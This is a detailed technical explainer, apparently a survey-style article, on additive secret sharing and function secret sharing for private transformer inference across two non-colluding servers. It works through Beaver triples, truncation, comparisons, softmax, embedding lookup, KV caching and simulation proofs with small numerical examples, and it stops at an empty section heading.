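# Additive secret sharing between two non-colluding servers for private language-model inference: what it hides and what it leaks

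## The two secrets, the parties and the idea of a share

Additive secret sharing splits a number into two numbers that each look random and that add up to the original. Cryptographers use it to compute on data that no single machine may read. The data's owner gives one of the two numbers to each of two servers, the servers compute on what they hold, and the intended recipient adds the two results. With a language model, the method can split both the user's text (the prompt) and the learned numbers that make up the model (its weights). The two servers then produce the answer together, and neither sees the prompt or the weights as long as their operators never pool what they hold. Servers run this way are called non-colluding. Running a finished model on a new input is called inference, so the whole task is called private inference.

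Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented secret sharing in 1979. Their schemes let a large enough group of holders rebuild a secret, such as an encryption key, while a smaller group learned nothing about it. In 1982 Andrew Yao introduced secure two-party computation, a way to compute on hidden data, with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. He generalized it in 1986, and Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson soon extended the idea to many parties by splitting every input into shares. These protocols were far too slow for practical use at the time, and the first large application, an electronic auction for Danish sugar beet, came only in 2008. Mohassel and Zhang (2017), in *SecureML*, applied the two-server form to machine learning. Data owners split their private data between two non-colluding servers,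 which train regression models and neural networks on it. Work on transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, came later, and Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, date its start to a 2022 system called Iron.

### What a cloud host sees

A prompt normally travels over the internet encrypted, but the server decrypts it because the model runs on plain numbers. The server's memory already holds the model's weights, and it now also holds the prompt, the activations (the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next) and finally the answer. Anyone who controls the server can copy all of this.

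Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a review of 62 systems, describe inputs and activations as fully exposed to the provider in standard cloud use. The activations matter as much as the prompt because they re-encode it. The same review mentions a published attack that reconstructed inputs from activations in a scheme that split the model between machines without cryptography. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SPRINT*, add that hosting also exposes the predictions and the model's parameters, and that a host that honours its contract can still suffer a breach. Some providers would rather not have the data at all because, as Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sigma*, a breach or a rogue employee turns readable user data into a legal liability.

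The number of secrets to protect depends on who owns the machines. When a company runs its own model in its own data centre, the only secret is the user's prompt. If it rents the machines, the model's weights are a second secret, because they are held in memory that someone else controls.

### The parties

The user holds the prompt and wants to hide both it and the answer from everyone else, including the model owner. The model owner holds the weights and wants to hide them from the users and the server operators. The two server operators supply the computing power and have no secrets of their own. The scheme is meant to prevent them from learning the prompt, the answer or the weights.

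The fifth role is the dealer. Two servers need specially prepared random numbers, such as the Beaver triples that let them multiply two hidden values. In many designs, a dealer generates these numbers before the prompt arrives and gives each server its part. According to Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, the dealer never sees an input, but everyone must trust it to generate the numbers correctly and to collude with neither server. The dealer need not be a separate company. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites systems with an outside dealer and one in which the user is the dealer. The two servers can also generate the numbers themselves by running another protocol.

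In this literature, "hiding the model" means hiding only its weights. The architecture, layer dimensions and input length usually stay visible, as Das and colleagues note.

### Splitting a number into shares

The arithmetic takes place in a ring, here the whole numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at 2ⁿ. To share a secret x, its owner draws a number x₀ uniformly at random from the ring and sets

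x₁ = x − x₀ (mod 2ⁿ).

One server gets x₀ and the other gets x₁. Adding them gives x back.

With n = 8, the numbers run from 0 to 255 and wrap around at 256. To share 25, if the random draw gives 200, the other share is 25 − 200 = −175, which wraps around to 81. Adding the shares gives 200 + 81 = 281, which is 25 after subtracting 256. To share 3, if a fresh draw gives 150, the other share is 109, since 150 + 109 = 259, which wraps around to 3.

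The first server's share carries no information about the secret, because the secret's owner drew it at random without looking at the secret. The owner computed the second server's share from the secret, but that share alone also reveals nothing about it. Suppose the second server holds 81. The random draw must have been 200 if the secret is 25, 178 if it is 3, and 175 if it is 0. For every possible secret, exactly one draw produces 81, and each draw has probability 1/256. The chance of seeing 81 is therefore 1/256 whatever the secret is, and the same holds for every other value the share could take. An operator who thought beforehand that 25 was twice as likely as 3 should still think so after seeing 81, even with unlimited computing power.

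The wrap-around is essential to hiding the secret. If the owner split 25 into two ordinary non-negative numbers, say 19 and 6, the holder of 19 would know the secret is at least 19.

Each value also needs a fresh random draw. Had the owner used 200 for both secrets, the second server would hold 81 and 59, whose difference is 22, the same as the difference between 25 and 3. Ma and colleagues avoid this by giving every number inside the model its own random mask, because two values under one mask would expose a relation between secret activations. Real systems also generate their random numbers from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator. The guarantee then depends on nobody being able to tell the generator's output from true randomness. This is weaker than the guarantee from the counting argument above, but most cryptography relies on it.

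The servers can do some computation directly on their shares. To add the two secrets, the first server adds 200 and 150 and gets 94 after wrapping; the second adds 81 and 109 and gets 190. The results are valid shares of the sum, since 94 + 190 = 284, which wraps to 28. The servers can also multiply a secret by a number they both know. To triple the 25, the first server turns 200 into 88, the second turns 81 into 243, and 88 + 243 = 331 wraps to 75. Neither operation needs a message between the servers. Multiplying two secrets together requires them to communicate, which accounts for much of the extra overhead of hiding the weights as well as the prompt.

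### From whole numbers to a model's numbers

Weights and activations are fractions, often negative, and a ring contains only whole numbers. Systems therefore use fixed-point encoding, which multiplies the real number by 2ᶠ and rounds to the nearest whole number, and then share the result. Pentyala et al. and Capano et al. both use a 64-bit ring with f = 16, so 0.75 becomes 0.75 × 65,536 = 49,152 and the smallest step between two values is about 0.000015. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the ring. In the 8-bit example, −25 is stored as 231, and a server that holds the share 200 cannot tell 25 from −25, because the other share might be 81 or 31. Multiplying two encoded numbers doubles the number of fractional bits, so the servers must then drop the extra bits, a step called truncation.

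2⁶⁴ is a practical choice because a 64-bit processor already wraps around at that point when an addition overflows, and the ring is large enough for the long sums of products that a neural network needs. However, the shares take up more memory than the original weights. A model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, while each of the two servers must hold a 64-bit share of every weight, which fills 56 gigabytes.

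Software turns a prompt into numbers in the usual way, by cutting the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. In *SPRINT*, the user does this on their own device and then splits the result into shares. The model, RoBERTa, represents each token by 768 numbers, so a 128-token input becomes 98,304 numbers, each split separately. The user can do the lookup because the table is public, but a company that wanted to keep its table secret could not give it to the user.

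### Three arrangements with similar names

Papers speak of "two-party" or "two-server" secure inference for set-ups that protect different things from different people.

| Arrangement | Who runs the two computing machines | What a cloud host can read |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced | Two independent operators | Neither the prompt nor the shared weights |
| Client-server | The user, and the model owner | The weights, if the owner's machine is rented |
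| Public weights | Two independent operators | The weights, which are no secret |

In the outsourced arrangement, the user splits the prompt, the model owner splits the weights, and both can then leave the computation to the servers. Each server returns its share of the answer to the user, who alone adds the two together. Capano and colleagues use this arrangement with a trusted dealer and two servers from different providers, but they split only a small part of the model. The owner starts from a public base model, trains a small set of added weights on private data, and splits only those into shares. Both servers hold the other parameters, about 99% of the total, in the clear. This is sensible when the base model is public, and it greatly reduces communication. It doesn't help a company whose entire model is proprietary, because every weight would have to be split and the servers would have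 to exchange the additional messages.

In the client-server arrangement, the two computing parties are the user's own machine and the model owner's server, with no outside operators. The user's machine has to take part until the answer is ready. *EncFormer* (2026) describes this as the standard setting, in which the client supplies the input and learns the output, and the server supplies the model. Gupta and colleagues also use it, but add a dealer. The arrangement is meant to keep the model owner from learning anything about the prompt, and the user from learning anything about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. But the owner's server holds the weights in the clear, so if the owner rents that server, the hosting provider has them too.

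Das and colleagues find that 49 of their 62 systems protect both the input and the model, but they define model privacy as keeping the server's weights from the client. The count therefore doesn't show how many systems hide both from a host. The label "two-party" also doesn't settle who runs the second machine. Their review describes two-party protocols as running directly between client and server, yet its corpus includes *FuseFSS*, which describes a system for two non-colluding servers.

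*FuseFSS* also uses the public-weights arrangement. The user splits the prompt between two servers, and the architecture and weights are public unless stated otherwise. Each server can therefore do every multiplication by a weight on its own, as with the tripling of 25 above. Pentyala and colleagues use the same arrangement for a model that predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein, where the drug is the trade secret. They argue that the drug's owner could download the public model but may lack the graphics processors or the working installation to run it. This seems fair, and would apply more strongly to a large language model than to a small biological one.

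Only the outsourced arrangement, which splits the prompt and all of the private weights into shares, hides both secrets from a cloud host. *FuseFSS* and the drug-binding system can also take shared weights, though the drug-binding paper reports more overhead in that mode. Interpreting a benchmark from either system therefore requires knowing whether the weights were shared.

### When two servers are one party

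The argument about the number 81 holds only if the operator who saw it did not also see the 200. Two virtual machines rented from one cloud company count as a single party in the protocol, because the company can read the memory of both and add the two shares to recover the secret.

Two companies with different owners and names can still depend on the same vendor, which can be harder to spot. IETF's *DAP* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body, covers a simpler use of two servers, collecting statistics from many devices. It advises deployments to avoid any common dependency that would let one vendor reassemble the data, such as both servers storing their unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage service. For inference, Pentyala and colleagues suggest two independent cloud providers, or the model owner and an independent organisation. The second option would suit a user who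 cares only about protecting the prompt. The only new protection it gives the model owner is against the organisation running the other server.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

The non-collusion assumption covers only what the operators do with each other, so a separate assumption covers how each behaves alone. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but studies everything that passes through its machine: its shares, the messages it receives and its random numbers. A malicious party may do anything, such as sending false values or stopping halfway.

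The semi-honest assumption fits some real threats well. An employee who copies a memory image, or an intruder who reads data without changing the program, is semi-honest in the technical sense. The assumption fits badly where the operator itself would gain from altering the software. Li and colleagues remark that a participant who refuses to send data can stop the inference while the data stays private. This does not extend to a party that sends wrong values and watches what comes back, because a proof for semi-honest parties does not cover that case. Protection against malicious parties requires extra checks that slow the computation, and most designers leave them out. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties, 4 allow for malicious ones, and 3 are unclear.

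## How two servers run a language model on shares

A transformer predicts one token at a time. It first replaces each token of the prompt with its embedding and adds numbers that encode the token's position. The resulting activations pass through a stack of blocks with the same layout, 12 in the small GPT-2 model and 32 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

Gupta and colleagues describe each block as having an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention combines information from different tokens. It multiplies the activations by weight matrices to get three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions, which the block uses to take a weighted average of the values. The feed-forward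 step multiplies by a weight matrix, applies a curve such as GELU or SiLU to every number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. After the last block, a final matrix gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

Most of this work is addition and multiplication, which are well suited to shares. The activation functions, softmax and normalisation also need comparisons, exponentials and division, and a server cannot do any of these using only its own share.

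### Multiplying two hidden numbers

The earlier examples, adding two shared values and tripling one, needed no messages between the servers. To add a public number, one server adds it to its share and the other does nothing, so this needs no messages either.

Multiplying two shared values is harder. Take x = 25, with shares 200 and 81, and w = 3, with shares 150 and 109. Writing out the product gives

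x·w = (200 + 81)(150 + 109) = 200·150 + 200·109 + 81·150 + 81·109.

The first server can compute 200·150 and the second can compute 81·109. The two middle terms, 200·109 and 81·150, each need one number from each server, but a server that sent its share to the other would reveal the secret.

Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. Before the inputs arrive, the dealer draws two random numbers a and b, computes c = ab, and splits all three into shares. Together they form a Beaver triple. The servers then open two numbers, d = x − a and e = w − b, which means that each server subtracts its shares, sends the results to the other, and adds the two halves. Since x = a + d and w = b + e,

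x·w = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Both servers now know d and e and hold shares of a, b and c, so each can compute its share of the right-hand side without communicating. With a = 77 and b = 140, the product wraps around to c = 28, and the calculation runs as follows.

| Value | First server | Second server | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 200 | 81 | 25 |
| w | 150 | 109 | 3 |
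| a | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| b | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| c | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| d = x − a, opened | 190 | 14 | 204 |
| e = w − b, opened | 50 | 69 | 119 |
| x·w | 47 | 28 | 75 |

For the last row, the first server computes 5 + 204·100 + 119·10 + 204·119 = 45,871, which wraps to 47. The second computes 23 + 204·40 + 119·67 = 16,156, which wraps to 28. Only the first server adds d·e, so that it counts once.

Opening 204 does not expose x, because the random value a hides it just as the random draw hides a secret in a share. In a 64-bit ring, each server sends two numbers, or 16 bytes, per multiplication and waits once for the other's message. Each wait, called a round, takes at least as long as the network's delay, however small the message is.

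### Matrices, and the price of hiding the weights

The same identity works for matrices. To multiply shared activations X by shared weights W, the dealer supplies random matrices A and B of the same shapes and their product C = AB. The servers open D = X − A and E = W − B and compute shares of C + DB + AE + DE.

Matrix triples greatly reduce the traffic between the servers. Suppose the servers multiply X, the 128 × 768 matrix for a 128-token prompt, by W, one of GPT-2's 768 × 768 weight matrices. This takes about 75 million multiplications, and using a separate triple for each would require opening 151 million numbers. With matrix triples, the servers open each entry of X and W only once, for a total of 688,128 numbers, so each server sends about 5.5 megabytes.

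Six sevenths of that traffic is for the weights. If the weights are public, none of the traffic is needed, because each server can multiply its own share of X by W locally. Hiding the weights therefore makes every multiplication by a weight matrix use up triples and require a round of communication. A system could in principle save some traffic by opening W − B once and reusing it for later prompts, since the weights do not change, but the dealer would still have to supply a fresh A and a matching C each time.

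Even when the weights are public, some multiplications still have two secret inputs. Queries and keys both depend on the prompt, so multiplying them requires triples, as does multiplying the attention proportions by the values. Partly for this reason, Pentyala and colleagues ruled out attention on the secret drug and built their model from convolutions with public filters. A designer who wants to run an existing language model cannot replace its attention this way.

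Graphics processors also need a workaround for these products. Their fast matrix routines use floating-point numbers, which represent every whole number exactly only up to about 2⁵³. A share can be any number below 2⁶⁴, and one rounding error in a share corrupts the secret. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021), a system for three servers, cuts each share into smaller pieces, for example of 16 bits, multiplies the pieces exactly in floating point, and reassembles the results.

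### Dropping the extra bits

The servers must truncate after every fixed-point multiplication. With 16 fractional bits, 0.75 times 0.5 becomes 49,152 × 32,768 = 1,610,612,736, which is 0.375 × 2³². To return to the usual format, the servers must divide by 2¹⁶, which gives 24,576, or 0.375 × 2¹⁶. If they skipped this step, the result of a chain of three multiplications would have 64 fractional bits, which would fill the entire ring. In a matrix product, the servers can add up all the terms and then truncate each entry of the result once.

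Truncation is difficult because each server cannot simply drop the last bits of its own share. In the 8-bit example, dropping the last two bits of 25 means dividing by 4 and rounding down, which gives 6. If each server does this to its share, 200 becomes 50 and 81 becomes 20, which add up to 70. The result is 64 too high because the original shares wrapped around 256 once when added, and a quarter of 256 is 64.

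Pentyala and colleagues use a shortcut that Mohassel and Zhang introduced, which requires no messages between the servers. One server shifts its share, and the other shifts the negative of its share and then flips the sign back. The result is correct to within the last bit, except for a small chance of a large error that depends on how close the value is to the edge of the ring. Gupta and colleagues avoid the shortcut because a later analysis found that it fails the standard security definition. Their exact method has to use a comparison to determine whether a wrap-around happened.

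### Comparing hidden numbers

Comparisons occur throughout a transformer. Softmax requires finding the largest score in a list, and GELU requires checking whether its input is negative. Both can be done by finding the sign of a hidden number, since u is at least v when u − v is not negative.

The sign of a number is its top bit, which depends on the top bits of the two shares and on whether adding the lower bits produces a carry. Finding the carry takes information from both servers. The older method converts the shares into separate shares of every bit, then adds them as a hardware circuit would. Tan and colleagues describe a system called CrypTen that works this way, keeping additive shares for matrix products and switching to shares of bits for the non-linear steps. A simple adder that handles the bits one after another takes about 64 rounds for a 64-bit number, as Pentyala and colleagues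 note, and faster adders send more data.

Function secret sharing allows most of this work to be done before the prompt arrives. Elette Boyle, Niv Gilboa and Yuval Ishai introduced it in 2015. The dealer splits a function g into two keys, one for each server. For any public input z, each server can use its key to compute a number on its own, and the two numbers add up to g(z). Neither key alone reveals g.

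For example, let g(z) be 1 when z is below a secret threshold of 3 and 0 otherwise, for inputs from 0 to 3. The dealer puts the four outputs in a table and splits each into additive shares modulo 256.

| Public input z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First server's key | 17 | 203 | 90 | 144 |
| Second server's key | 240 | 54 | 167 | 112 |

For z = 1, the servers read 203 and 54, which add up to 257 and wrap to 1. Neither row alone shows where the outputs change from 1 to 0.

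Such a table for 63-bit inputs would need 2⁶³ entries, so practical schemes compress it. Each key holds a random starting value and a short correction for every bit of the input. To evaluate its key, a server moves down a binary tree, one level per bit, and scrambles its current value at each level. The two servers hold different values as long as the input's bits match those of the secret threshold. At the first bit where the input and threshold differ, the corrections make the servers' outputs add up to 1 if the input is smaller and to 0 if it is larger. From then on both servers hold the same value, and their later outputs cancel. By the formula in Gupta and colleagues' paper, a key for 63-bit comparisons is a little under a kilobyte.

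The scheme hides the function but requires a public input. The servers must compare a secret value x, so they mask it first. The dealer draws a random number r and gives the servers shares of it, and the servers open the masked value x̂ = x + r. As with the Beaver triple, x̂ is equally likely to be any number in the ring, whatever x is.

The sign of x then follows from the subtraction x = x̂ − r. The top bit of x is the top bit of x̂, flipped if the top bit of r is 1, and flipped again if the lower bits of x̂ are smaller than those of r, since the subtraction then borrows from the top bit. The servers know the top bit of x̂ and hold shares of the top bit of r. They use the keys for the last condition, which compares a public number with a secret threshold.

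Suppose x is −25, which the ring stores as 231, and r is 180. The servers open 231 + 180 = 411, which wraps to 155. The top bits of 155 and 180 are both 1 and cancel. The lower bits are 27 and 52. Because 27 is smaller than 52, there is a borrow, and the result is 1, meaning negative. If x were 25, the servers would open 205, whose lower bits are 77, so there would be no borrow and the result would be 0.

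The servers get the answer as shares, so neither learns the sign. They can multiply the shared answer by other hidden values, for example to compute ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Pentyala and colleagues give the following resource requirements for a 64-bit ring.

| Operation | Rounds | Bits each server sends |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, or multiplying by a public number | 0 | 0 |
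| Multiplying two shared values | 1 | 128 |
| Finding the sign | 1 | 64 |
| ReLU | 3 | 320 |
| Largest of 128 values | 21 | 40,640 |

### Sigma's masked values

Sigma, a system by Gupta and colleagues, applies the mask-and-keys idea to the whole model. It treats the model as a circuit in which each operation is a gate and each number passed between gates travels on a wire.

Before the prompt arrives, the dealer draws a separate random mask for every wire. For a gate that computes g, with mask r on the input wire and mask s on the output wire, it prepares two keys for the function

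g(x̂ − r) + s.

The function removes the input mask, applies the gate and adds the output mask. Each server gets one of the two keys. A party that owns an input, such as the user who owns the prompt, also learns the masks on its input wires.

When the prompt arrives, the user adds the masks to it and sends the result to the other party. Both parties then evaluate their keys on the same masked value to get shares of the masked output, which they exchange and add. For example, if a ReLU gate has input mask 180 and output mask 60, an input of 25 appears as 205. The keys might give 142 and 199, which add up to 85 modulo 256, the true output of 25 plus the mask of 60. The next gate's keys were made for an input mask of 60, so the parties can evaluate them on this result. At the end, the owner of the output subtracts the last mask.

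Sigma is built for a client-server setting, where the user is one of the two parties. Ma and colleagues use the same kind of wires with two outside servers, to which the user sends only additive shares. Each server adds its share of the mask to its share of the value, and the two exchange the results to open the masked value.

Only one server sees each share, but both servers see every masked value. A masked value is kept secret only by its mask, which only the dealer knows in full. A dealer who also saw the masked values could read every activation in the model.

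One mask must never cover two different values, because a server could subtract the masked values and learn the difference between the originals, since x̂ − ŷ = x − y. The same leak occurs when an owner splits two secrets with one random draw. If the server also knows one of the values, perhaps because it comes from a standard opening that every prompt shares, it can recover the mask and then the other value. Reusing masks across prompts would cause the same problem, because a server could compare masked activations from different prompts. Ma and colleagues therefore use masks, keys and triples once and then discard them. They also make sure that the size of a key does not depend on the mask inside it, and they keep every bit derived from a mask in shares, because even one revealed carry bit would narrow down the mask and hence the secret.

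Opening the same value again under the same mask is harmless because the servers see a number they already have, so a stored W − B would be safe as long as the weights stay the same.

Masked values also allow exact truncation. To drop the last f bits of x in an n-bit ring, Gupta and colleagues use the identity

⌊x/2ᶠ⌋ = ⌊x̂/2ᶠ⌋ − ⌊r/2ᶠ⌋ + 2ⁿ⁻ᶠ·[x̂ < r] − [x̂ mod 2ᶠ < r mod 2ᶠ],

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The first bracket corrects for the wrap-around and the second for a borrow from the dropped bits. With x = 25, r = 251, n = 8 and f = 2, the masked value is 20, and the formula gives 5 − 62 + 64 − 1 = 6, as it should.

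The servers often know in advance that a value lies well away from the edge of the ring. In that case, the top bits of x̂ and r determine the first bracket, and the servers only need to do the short comparison in the second. This version takes one round and two bits of communication.

### Curves, softmax and normalisation

Once the servers can compare shared numbers, they could compute all the remaining functions with lookup tables. The dealer's keys expand into shares of a long list that contains a single 1, at a position set by the mask. The servers use the public masked index to line up the 1 with the right table entry. Each server then multiplies every table entry by its share of the matching list value and adds the results. The servers have to include every entry, because skipping some would reveal where the answer was not. The work therefore grows with the size of the table, and a table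 for 50-bit numbers would need 2⁵⁰ entries, so most of the ingenuity in Sigma goes into making the tables small.

GELU differs noticeably from ReLU only near zero, and the gap is the same for x and −x. For an input of 1, ReLU gives 1 and GELU gives about 0.84. For −1, they give 0 and about −0.16, so the gap is about 0.16 both times. With the 12 fractional bits that Sigma uses, the gap disappears outside the range from −4 to 4. The servers therefore compute ReLU, take the absolute value of the input, limit it to this range, keep 8 bits of it, and look up the gap in a table of 256 entries. SiLU, which the Llama 2 models use, works the same way over the range from −16 to 16, with 1,024 entries.

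*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses polynomials instead of tables in a system for three servers. It approximates GELU(x) as 0 when x is below −4, as x when x is above 3, and with two polynomials in between. The servers use three comparisons to pick the right piece, and the largest error is about 0.014.

To compute softmax, the servers first find the largest score in each row by a knockout tournament, which takes 127 comparisons in 7 levels for 128 scores. They subtract it from every score, so that all the exponents are zero or negative. With 12 fractional bits, e⁻¹⁶ rounds to zero, so the servers only need to handle exponents between −16 and 0, which fit in 16 bits. One table for 16-bit inputs would have 65,536 entries. Sigma instead splits the input into an upper and a lower half, looks up the exponential of each in a 256-entry table, and multiplies the two results, which takes about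 a hundredth of the computation. The servers then add up the exponentials, look up the inverse of the total in another table, and multiply each exponential by it. In GPT-style models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the servers can skip nearly half of the comparisons and exponentials.

Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread, which requires computing one over a square root. The input to that calculation has no useful upper or lower limit, so Sigma converts it to a 13-bit floating-point form, with 6 bits for its size and 7 for its leading digits, and looks up the result in a table of 8,192 entries.

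Ma and colleagues observe that most of these functions can be computed in the same three steps: find the interval that contains the input, fetch its coefficients, and evaluate a simple polynomial. Their compiler turns each such function into one batch of comparisons and one lookup on the masked value. Developers therefore don't have to design a separate protocol for each function, which removes a source of subtle errors in handling wrap-arounds and signs.

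Some systems have avoided the hard functions by changing the model. Dong and colleagues report that an earlier system, MPCFormer, did not implement the usual normalisation and used a simpler kind to estimate how long it would take. When they made the same swap in an unencrypted BERT model, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing. Timings made with this swap therefore do not show how long a working model would take.

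### Looking up a secret token

A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, which would be trivial if the servers could see the token, but secret sharing hides it from them. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025) reports that most private systems assume the lookup has already happened. To do the lookup themselves, users would need the embedding table, which is part of the model. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million of the model's 124 million weights. That is nearly a third of the model, too much to give to users if the weights are meant to stay secret.

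The user can avoid needing the embedding table by sending a one-hot row for each token, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position. Multiplying this row by the table gives the token's embedding. Pentyala and colleagues do this for the characters of a drug's formula. Their table is public, so each server can multiply its share of the row locally, and their alphabet has only 65 symbols. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each row takes about 400 kilobytes in a 64-bit ring, and a 128-token prompt takes about 51 megabytes per server. If the table were secret-shared, the multiplication would also require triples. In MPCFormer, the user also builds the row, and Dong and colleagues object that this forces developers to cut the step out of the existing model and move it to the user's device.

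In *PUMA*, the user sends only shares of the token's number. The servers compare it with every position in the vocabulary to get shares of the one-hot row, then multiply that row by the secret-shared embedding table. This hides both the token and the table without changing the model, but it requires one equality test per vocabulary entry for every token. On GPT-2, *PUMA* sent less than half as much data as MPCFormer for a 16-token input, but slightly more for a 64-token input (7.8 gigabytes against 7.3). Dong and colleagues attribute the shrinking advantage to the lookup.

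Another method rotates the table. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) describes a three-party version for computing functions from small tables. The party that holds the table rotates it by a secret random amount and gives the other two shares of both the rotated table and the amount. Those two reveal to each other the index minus the rotation, and each takes its share of the entry at that position. Masks can't be reused here either, so every lookup needs a newly rotated table. For GPT-2's embeddings, that would mean about 309 megabytes of fresh shares per server for each token.

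Sigma, by Gupta and colleagues, gives protocols for matrix products, truncation, activation functions, softmax and normalisation, but none for looking up a secret token in a secret table. Its lookup protocol for small tables requires the table to be public. Sigma hides the weights from the user, so anyone deploying it would have to add a protocol for this lookup or release the embeddings.

### Choosing the next token and repeating

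After multiplying by the final matrix, the servers hold shares of one score for each vocabulary entry. The simplest way to finish is for both servers to send all their shares to the user, who adds them to recover the scores and picks a token. For GPT-2, each server sends about 400 kilobytes per token, and the user can choose at random among the likely tokens without extra work for the servers. But the user's device must take part in generating every token. The user also sees every score, which reveals more about the weights than the chosen token would. In *PUMA*, the servers also return their results to the user.

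The servers could instead pick the highest-scoring token without revealing it. For GPT-2, this takes a tournament of 50,256 comparisons in 16 levels, with each winner's position kept alongside its score. Ma and colleagues leave finding maximums, sorting and selecting the top few scores to standard protocols outside their compiler.

If the servers choose each token on shares, neither server sees it, and the user can go offline until the answer is complete. Without the user to look up the next embedding, the servers need one of the lookup methods that work on a secret-shared token number. They also cannot see the marker that ends a text, so they must either run for a fixed number of steps or open one bit after each token that indicates whether to stop. If they opened the token itself to save work, both operators could read the answer as it was generated.

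The model then runs again with the new token added. *CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases, one that processes the whole prompt at once and one that produces tokens one by one. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so ordinary software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. For each new token, it computes only one new query, key and value per attention head and compares the query with the stored keys. The attention work per token then grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas recomputing everything would make it grow with the square of that length.

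Storing this state as additive shares requires no new cryptography. Each server keeps its shares of the attention keys and values and appends the new ones. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, that is 262,144 numbers per token, or about 2.1 megabytes on each server. The servers still need fresh masks, cryptographic keys and triples for every new token.

The problem is harder under homomorphic encryption, in which a server computes directly on encrypted numbers. Each operation adds noise, and too much noise makes the data unreadable. Zhang and colleagues combine this encryption with secret sharing between a user and a server. When the noise in the stored keys and values gets too high, the server masks them and sends them to the user, who decrypts and re-encrypts them without seeing what they contain. *Cachemir* (Yu, Xiong and Chen, 2026) keeps the cache under homomorphic encryption alone and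 takes just under 100 seconds on a graphics processor to generate each token with Llama-3-8B.

Zhang and colleagues found that most earlier systems stop at classifying a text or predicting a single next token. Gupta and colleagues' main measurements also cover only a single pass, over 128 tokens. *PUMA* produced a second token with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, but its traffic suggests that it kept no cache. The servers exchanged 0.9 gigabytes to process four tokens and 1.8 gigabytes to process eight. The second output token added another 2.1 gigabytes, about what a fresh pass over nine tokens would need. Without a cache, a 200-token reply would require processing the prompt 200 times.

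## What the security proofs establish

During inference, each server sees its own shares, its part of the preprocessing material and every message from the other server. The claim that this reveals nothing about the prompt or the weights rests on a simulation proof. The proof describes a program, called the simulator, that has no access to the secrets, and shows that nobody could tell its output from what a server sees in a real run. Anything a server could work out from the real messages, it could also work out from the simulator's output, so it learns nothing about the secrets by taking part in the protocol.

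A simulation proof shows only that a protocol adds nothing to what a server already knows about the secret. The server may already know, for example, that the secret is English text. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on simulation proofs, explains that such prior knowledge makes it hard to define security precisely as the server "learning nothing".

### Simulating one multiplication

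In the earlier multiplication of x = 25 by w = 3, the first server starts with the shares 200 and 150, and the dealer gives it 10, 100 and 5 as its part of the Beaver triple. It receives the messages 14 and 69, computes the opened values 204 and 119, and ends with 47 as its share of the product. Cryptographers call these numbers together the server's view.

The same view also fits other secrets. If x had been 3 and the dealer had drawn a = 55 instead of 77, the first server would have seen the same numbers.

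| Value hidden from the first server | If x = 25 | If x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Second server's share of x | 81 | 59 |
| a | 77 | 55 |
| Second server's share of a | 67 | 45 |
| c = ab | 28 | 20 |
| Second server's share of c | 23 | 15 |
| Second server's share of the product | 28 | 218 |

The message about x is 14 in both cases, since 81 − 67 and 59 − 45 both equal 14. The dealer is as likely to draw 55 as 77, so the view makes neither secret more probable than it was before.

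A simulator can produce such a view without knowing x or w. It gets only the server's own input shares, 200 and 150, and its output share, 47. It draws random numbers for the server's shares of a and b and for the two messages, say 31, 7, 90 and 12. The opened values are then (200 − 31) + 90, which wraps to 3, and (150 − 7) + 12 = 155. Only the share of c is missing, and the simulator solves for the value that makes the result come out as 47:

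c₀ = 47 − 3·7 − 155·31 − 3·155 = −5,244, which wraps to 132.

In a real run, the first four numbers are also uniformly random, and the share of c satisfies the same equation. The real and simulated views therefore have identical distributions, so even an adversary with unlimited computing power could not tell them apart. The full definition compares each view together with both servers' outputs, because the output shares are also random and the simulated view must be consistent with them.

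Butler, Aspinall and Gascón (2018), in *How to Simulate It in Isabelle*, checked a proof of this kind by computer. In their version, each of two parties owns one of the factors, and a trusted initialiser acts as the dealer. They wrote the real view and the simulator as short programs in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that both produce the same distribution. They work modulo a prime instead of a power of two, but the main step works in both settings: adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one gives a uniformly random one.

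For comparisons, the proof must also simulate the function-secret-sharing key that each server holds. The simulator can use a key generated for any threshold, because one key alone does not reveal its threshold.

### The theorem and its conditions

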